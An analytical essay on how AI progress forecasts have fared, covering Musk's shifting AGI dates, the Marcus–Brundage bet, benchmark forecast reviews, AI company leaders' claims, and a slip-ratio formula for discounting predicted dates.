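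### How Musk's AGI dates have moved

| Date of statement | Claim | Date given | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | AGI | 2029 | About 7 years |
| April 2024 | Smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | 21 months |
| December 2025 (reported) | AGI | Perhaps 2026, or within two years | Up to 24 months |
| January 2026 | Smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 11–23 months |
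| August 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | 16 months |
| September 2026 | Ahead of humans in all fields | End of 2027 or 2028 | 15–27 months |

Musk first brought his predicted date for AGI forward by about four years, but since then it has moved back roughly as fast as time has passed. In the 29 months between April 2024 and September 2026, it moved back by 24 to 36 months. Fortune (2024) covered the prediction he made in April 2024 with a reminder of his earlier misses. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) focused on his repeating "next year", which he had also said in May 2024. Measured to early December 2026, the April 2024 prediction has a slip ratio of at least 1.5, if fulfilling it requires AI to match the best humans at every kind of intellectual work.

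Marcus says that Musk "quietly" pushed back the date of the same prediction. That is mostly fair, but the predictions are not identical. *Smarter Than Elon* (Tangermann) reports that in April 2024 Musk defined AGI as "smarter than the smartest human". His August 2026 prediction leaves out physical work. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports his September prediction, which covers every field.

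Musk has also given separate, later dates for AI that outthinks all of humanity together. In April 2024 he said it was five years away. At Davos in January 2026 he said it would come in 2030 or 2031, according to ForkLog's *Musk Predicts Optimus Launch and AGI Emergence by 2026*. His July 2026 prediction, reported in Ingham's (2026) *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, fits this series better than the series in the table.

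Musk's original date for AGI, 2029, has not yet come, whereas his 2015 date for self-driving cars was more than four years overdue when Marcus wrote his letter. Musk's most recent AGI dates are earlier than 2029, and as with self-driving, his oldest forecast may prove to be his best. He has also been more careful on occasion, giving xAI's planned Grok 5 model only a 10% chance of reaching AGI, according to The Hans India's *Elon Musk Pushes AGI Goal Forward*.

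### The bet somebody took

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did agree to a bet with Marcus on December 30, 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, in which case Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even on average (20,000 ÷ 22,000).

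The tasks include four of the five from 2022, leaving out cooking because the two men excluded robotics. The others are writing short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement. One system needn't do everything, but ten entirely separate ones won't count. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, say $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has built a system for it.

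On September 2, 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of these tasks. That looks too low now. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Translating other people's proofs is a different job, but a system that can write a new proof on that scale can probably do most of that job. The remaining doubt is about consistency, since the agreed test requires success on 20 papers out of 20.

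AI is also closer to completing the discovery task than it was when Marcus wrote. Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis, which may be too much human involvement to qualify. But in October, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of a much faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science. The judges would have to decide whether a result in mathematics or computer science is a "scientific" discovery of Nobel calibre.

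Several other tasks include requirements such as "reliably", "bug-free" and "without hallucinating". A model that succeeds nearly every time can still fail these tasks, and the judges will have to decide how many errors to allow. Such rulings are hard even for forecasters judging their own predictions. In *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster who had thought a mathematics prediction had "clearly fallen" looked more closely and found it "a bit more ambiguous than I assumed".

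Brundage also needs AI to do at least one of the book, screenplay and discovery tasks, even if it does all the other seven. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. Brundage's position has improved since then, but with only 13 months left he still looks unlikely to win.

The same site's forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of the five 2022 tasks before 2030. So they expected Marcus to win his bet with Brundage but to lose the 2022 bet, which Musk ignored, unless the single-system rule decided it in Marcus's favor. An AI could have met the terms of the 2022 bet without being able to cook or drive.

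### Marcus's own forecasts

Marcus has a good record on Musk's dates. In the 2022 letter he guaranteed that Tesla wouldn't ship level-five cars that year or the next, and it didn't. He was also right that AI would not surpass the best humans at all intellectual work by the end of 2025. In April 2024 he listed 14 things he doubted AI would do by that deadline, while allowing that he might be wrong about a few. Half of them, such as cleaning an unfamiliar house or riding a mountain bike through a forest, need a body or a vehicle, and his doubts about those have held up well.

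These successes, like Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions, give little idea of when the technology will arrive. Marcus's longer-range technical claims are a harder test, and his record on them is mixed. In 2022 he wrote that his chart of what AI could and couldn't do had scarcely changed in about five years. He also expected AGI to require moving beyond heavy dependence on deep learning, and thought seven years might not be enough to invent the other tools it needed.

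His warning about rare cases has held up well for cars, but his description of AI as still struggling with reasoning no longer holds in 2026. He could fairly answer that the Riemann proof relied on Lean, a strict logical checker of the kind he has long wanted to see used alongside neural networks. But a neural network found the proof, and nothing in the letter gave readers reason to expect such a proof within five years.

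### What carries over from cars and rockets

Marcus's second point, about rare cases, is the best reason to think self-driving belongs in the same reference class as AGI. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led Waymo to stop freeway rides and recall the software in 3,871 vehicles. It resumed the rides in late July. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11. Waymo said the November incidents on the first freeway caused no collisions or injuries, and it then paused freeway rides everywhere.

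So a company with millions of successful rides can still struggle with roadworks, and it can't just try again when it gets them wrong. In mathematics, a model can fail a thousand times with little harm, because a checker rejects the bad proofs and one good one is enough. AI should progress faster where people can easily check its work, and more like self-driving cars where mistakes are harmful or hard to spot. Medical advice and unsupervised control of important computer systems are in the second group. Software is somewhere in between, since tests catch many bugs but not all.

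How reliable a product must be before release matters more than whether it is hardware or software. Full Self-Driving and xAI's Grok 3 are both software, but Grok 3 came two months late, while Musk's dates for Full Self-Driving slipped by more than his dates for rockets. Tesla's software had to be safe in traffic before anyone could remove the driver, whereas xAI could release a chatbot that made mistakes.

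Regulation and physical testing are less of an obstacle to AGI than to self-driving cars. California took Waymo off its freeways six days after the first November incident, but an American company can release a language model without a comparable permit. A rocket company may lose a vehicle in each test, while an AI company can run many experiments at once. AI does depend on chips and data centres, which take time to build. In April 2024 Musk blamed a chip shortage for delays to the next version of Grok.

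Some AI milestones have also arrived early. A reader of Brooks's 2019 essay recalled that in 2014 experts thought it would take at least ten years for a program to beat the best human players at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016. A reference class of only cars and rockets omits such cases, so it makes long delays look more typical of AI than they have been.

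The gap between a capability and its wide use is the part of the self-driving comparison that best applies to AGI, but it applies only to some claims. According to FutureSearch, Waymo's announced figure rose from 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026, and was still "over half a million" in November. Actual ridership may have kept growing in that time. Hubbard (2026) calculated in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September, its busiest month there, though nearly half its miles carried no passenger. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

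A forecast that AI will transform the economy by some date has to allow for this kind of lag. Marcus makes this point about today's models, noting that the economy has "scarcely budged." But most of Musk's AGI dates are about what AI will be able to do, and slow adoption isn't evidence against them.

### When a track record is a fair argument

Marcus's appeal to Musk's record is legitimate as far as it goes. Musk has made many dated predictions, outsiders can check them, and the errors mostly run in one direction. Ignoring that would be foolish. What the record can establish is easiest to see from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

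$$\frac{P(\text{soon} \mid \text{Musk's date})}{P(\text{not soon} \mid \text{Musk's date})} = \frac{P(\text{soon})}{P(\text{not soon})} \times \frac{P(\text{Musk's date} \mid \text{soon})}{P(\text{Musk's date} \mid \text{not soon})}$$

The last fraction measures how much Musk's announcement should change a listener's beliefs. If he says "next year" whether or not the technology is close, the fraction is about 1 and the listener's beliefs shouldn't change. The announcement would count *against* early AGI only if the fraction were below 1, meaning that Musk was more likely to name a near date when AGI was far off than when it was close. Nothing in his record suggests that. Marcus argues that Musk's projections always err in the direction that raises his companies' share prices, which is a reason to distrust them but doesn't show that AGI is far off.

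Critics are wrong to treat Musk's discredited forecast as evidence that AGI is far off, or to use his record to dismiss evidence that doesn't depend on him. A computer-checked proof, for example, is equally valid no matter who predicted it. Marcus's 2022 letter mostly avoids these mistakes, because Musk's record is only the first of its five points and the technical points don't depend on it.

A record of missed deadlines counts most when the new promise closely resembles the old ones. Musk has predicted that within five years Tesla will make a million Optimus humanoid robots a year, and that they will look after children. This prediction involves the same speaker and company as the self-driving ones, and the robots, like the cars, have to be safe around people in situations their makers didn't foresee.

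## How AI company leaders' forecasts have fared and how to discount them

Earlier AI forecasts are the closest precedents for new ones, and enough have come due to check. Many came true early. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still expected too little. Company leaders were mostly the only group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd reckons that reading a leader's "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have worked well, which is a slip ratio between 1 and 3.

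Several of the forecasts come from LEAP, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public by the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. Most of the panel expected a lower score, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue (sales at the current rate, extended to a full year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July.

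The largest error was about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. AI solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026 with a computer-checked proof, which gives a slip ratio of about 0.06. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few who expected it, and Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

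Todd's comparison is somewhat biased towards finding forecasts too slow, because in October 2026 a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too slow but not yet too fast. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by December may still turn out too high. The finding about company leaders covers only their short-range claims, because 18 months is long enough to test "six months" but not "by 2030". Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and GDP so far.

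### Forecasts for 2025, benchmark by benchmark

A review by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, avoids the timing problem because all its questions closed at the end of 2025. Around the start of that year, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
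| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer chores) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some of them could see new results before answering, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-Bench score to 71.7% soon after the survey opened. They greatly underestimated revenue, expecting $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together when the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct one would have produced only $19.2 billion.

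These people weren't typical, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Yet they correctly predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, while most of the LEAP panel, asked months later, expected less than 32% for the end of 2026. Enthusiasm alone doesn't explain their success, because respondents who expected human-level AI later did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference wasn't significant.

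Bolder forecasters did predict faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the non-profit AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised that estimate to about 75%. Dividing 1 by the pace gives slip ratios of 1.5 and 1.3. But even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

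### What the leaders said

Company leaders rarely forecast benchmark scores. They talk about jobs, code and genius-level AI, usually in interviews, and many of their claims are hard to judge right or wrong.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | June–September 2025 | Miss |
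| Amodei, March 2025 | In twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all" of it | March 2026 | Too hedged to score |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | In 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Altman, June 2025 | "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Hit |
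| Anthropic, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners" in many fields in two to four years | 2027–2029 | Not yet due |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | 2030–2035 | Not yet due |

Amodei's claim about code is the one critics quote most. He made it on March 10, 2025, in an interview published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He didn't say whose code he meant, but for the whole industry he was far off. That autumn, The Information had Anthropic's chatbot grade the prediction, and it gave an F based on surveys that put AI's share of production code at 20% to 25%.

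Amodei's forecast was closer if he meant code at Anthropic, but it was still wrong. Seven months after the interview, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote around half of the code that staff merged into the company's shared codebase. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, guessed that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months from the forecast. That is a slip ratio of 2 to 3.3, using 4.5 months as the middle of Amodei's range.

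How Amodei's forecast fared depends on which code is counted. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding tool, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, Fortune (2026) reported. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that in May Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code. A footnote explains that when the company's leaders say 90% or more, they include scripts and experimental code that staff never merge. If that code counts, Amodei was probably a few months late, but for merged code alone Anthropic still couldn't document 90% after 14 months.

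Redwood objected more to how Amodei later defended the prediction than to its optimism. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams". He was describing the present state of his own company, and a leader who won't acknowledge a missed forecast gives listeners less reason to trust the next one.

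AI's share of code can also overstate its effect on human work. Redwood guessed that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code might still be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post whose author had saved the prediction for a year expecting to laugh at it, concluded that the prediction might by then be true of all new code in the world. But much of that code belongs to programs nobody would have written before, so AI's share can rise without AI replacing much human work.

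Altman's claim about agents has a similar problem. He added that they would "materially change the output of companies", without saying which companies or by how much. Coding agents clearly changed Anthropic's output in 2025, when Claude's share of merged code rose from a few percent to perhaps half, but most companies saw no comparable change. This year's results in mathematics clearly fulfilled his prediction of "novel insights", although a much smaller discovery would have done so too.

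AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. As of September, this small website had settled five well-known forecasts and marked four as missed, including Amodei's on code and Altman's on agents. This doesn't necessarily contradict Todd, because he asks by how much a forecast missed, while the site counts a delay of months the same as a delay of decades. The site also marks as missed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, on the grounds that the number of radiologists grew. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad, but employment figures can't show whether deep learning reads scans better than radiologists do.

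### The claims that come due next

Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" is the most important one still pending, and the company defined the term better than most leaders define AGI. It means AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do at a computer. In another post, Redwood Research proposed counting the prediction as false if, by July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research, other remote scientific work or most remote office jobs.

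In late 2025 Redwood gave the prediction about a 6% chance, mainly because it required much faster progress than existing trends. One of those trends comes from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. On that trend, AI would succeed at about half of 16-hour software tasks and about 80% of three-hour ones by the end of 2026. Models reached both marks by around mid-2026. So the sceptical case was off too, because it expected slower progress, at least on the trend it relied on most. Reaching those marks is still a long way from automating science.

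Amodei has been vaguer about the date than his company. In the same month that Anthropic wrote "late 2026 or early 2027", he told his interviewer that powerful AI was two, three or "maybe four years" away, with "70 or 80 percent confidence". In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was likely if current trends held for "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. That is roughly 5 to 17 months later than the date Anthropic gave 15 months earlier, but it still falls within the range he gave in the interview.

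### The discount as a formula

A track record can be turned into a correction with simple arithmetic:

$$\text{corrected date} = \text{day of announcement} + k \times \text{announced lead}$$

Here $k$ is the typical slip ratio of the reference class. When Brooks doubled Musk's wait for Mars, he was using $k = 2$.

Suppose the head of an AI company says in December 2026 that some system will arrive in two years. With $k = 5.4$, from Tesla's driverless taxis, two years become 10.8 and the corrected date is late 2037. With $k = 1.2$ they become 2.4, and the date is spring 2029. Both ratios can come from Musk's forecasts about self-driving, since 1.2 is the figure for his 2014 prediction. Other classes give dates in between:

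| Reference class | $k$ | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable predictions in *AI 2027* | 1.3–1.5 | Second half of 2029 |
| Todd's rule for AI company leaders | 1–3 | End of 2028 to end of 2032 |
| Amodei on 90% of Anthropic's code | 2–3.3 | End of 2030 to summer 2033 |
| SpaceX's new flight hardware | 3.2 | Spring 2033 |
| Tesla's driverless taxis | 5.4 | Late 2037 |

The size of the discount therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class. The speaker matters because some people forecast more carefully than others. Applying the Tesla ratio to Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years would move AGI to somewhere between 2052 and 2079. That would adjust his forecast for Musk's record, even though he had already allowed much more time than Musk. The kind of claim matters too, because forecasts of test scores have recently come true on time or early, while claims about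 how people will work have tended to run late.

How much to discount a forecast also depends on how far ahead it looks. If Amodei's 4.5-month forecast took 15 months to come true, it was about ten months late. We can't tell from this one miss whether a two-year forecast would slip in proportion, by more than four years, or by the same ten months, coming true in autumn 2029. The shorter delay might apply if Amodei's forecast was late because it had to wait for one more generation of models.

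Leaving out open misses makes $k$ too low. Suppose a leader has made five promises. Two came true, with ratios of 1 and 1.5. The other three are overdue, and their ratios have already passed 2, 3 and 4. The two finished promises average 1.25, but the median of all five is at least 2. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and the methods they use, called survival analysis, work for promises too. Forecasts that aren't yet due also need care, because early successes enter the record before failures do.

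### How much to trust people who are selling AI

One reason to discount AI company leaders' forecasts is that their companies need money. They spend enormous sums before earning them back, and investors are more likely to back, and recruits to join, a company that expects to transform the world in two years than one that expects to take 20. Redwood pointed out that Amodei had an incentive to suggest both that his prediction had come true and that AI was advancing quickly. Some dates are also targets, and repeating them as forecasts overstates what the leaders claimed. In October 2025, Altman announced an internal goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 and said that OpenAI might completely fail to meet it.

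Still, the incentives don't all favour early dates. Anthropic wants governments to believe its warnings about AI, as Redwood also noted, and repeated false alarms would undermine that trust. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI development to slow down, CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign that we need to slow down"*. That would be an odd request if he only wanted to attract investors, although warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power.

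Leaders also know things that outsiders don't. Anthropic's staff were using its Mythos Preview model before outsiders could. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller. Redwood's sketch of what "powerful AI by early 2027" would require had research engineers working only 1.8 times as fast by March 2026. Leaders who had seen such results had good reason to expect rapid progress. But early access puts them months ahead of outsiders, which helps much more with a forecast for next year than with one for 2035.

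Some critics of the companies have also been wrong. In November 2024 the AI sceptic Ed Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company". Dan Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, checked this against Meta's accounts and found that revenue grew 22% in 2025, to $201 billion. Luu, who says he has no particular financial stake in AI, wrote partly in answer to sceptics who dismiss everyone optimistic about it as a self-interested liar. But forecasters who aren't selling AI can still be inaccurate. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025.

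A modest discount fits this record best. A $k$ between 1 and 3 is reasonable for near-term claims about what AI will be able to do, and it should probably be higher for claims about wide use. The record contains very little evidence about claims made five or more years ahead.

### What is left after the discount

Discounting a leader's forecast, as with Musk's dates, only removes the evidence it seemed to provide. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to AI surpassing all human experts before 2029, and then the head of an AI company says it will happen. If the leader would say so 90% of the time when it was going to happen and 30% of the time when it wasn't, Bayes' rule raises the chance to 43%. If the leader would say so 90% of the time either way, the chance stays at 20%.

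Using the discount formula to move a leader's date from 2028 to 2037 can make the forecast look cautious, but the new date still depends on the leader's number. Someone who thinks that number is worthless should rely on the other evidence instead of adjusting it.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams doubts that superintelligence is imminent but accepts that the case for it doesn't depend on trusting executives. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. METR also assessed Anthropic from outside and found that its models had been improving nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because AI was speeding up the work (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Williams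 thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that change will be slower and smaller than enthusiasts expect.

Forecasters outside the companies have used such evidence to set their own dates. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for AI that automates coding, which had been late 2029. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026 sharply shortened the project's forecasts again. The forecasters all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They aren't selling AI, but they aren't fully independent of the industry either, because their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one company. They have also predicted progress too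 early before. AI took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as *AI 2027* predicted, and the same error now would move a forecast of the end of 2027 to the middle of 2028.

Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI start-up Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he debated Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, even later than the date the Tesla ratio gave for the imaginary two-year promise. But he still put the chance of AI surpassing any human expert before 2029, just over two years away, at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. A single corrected date leaves out the chance of such an early upheaval.
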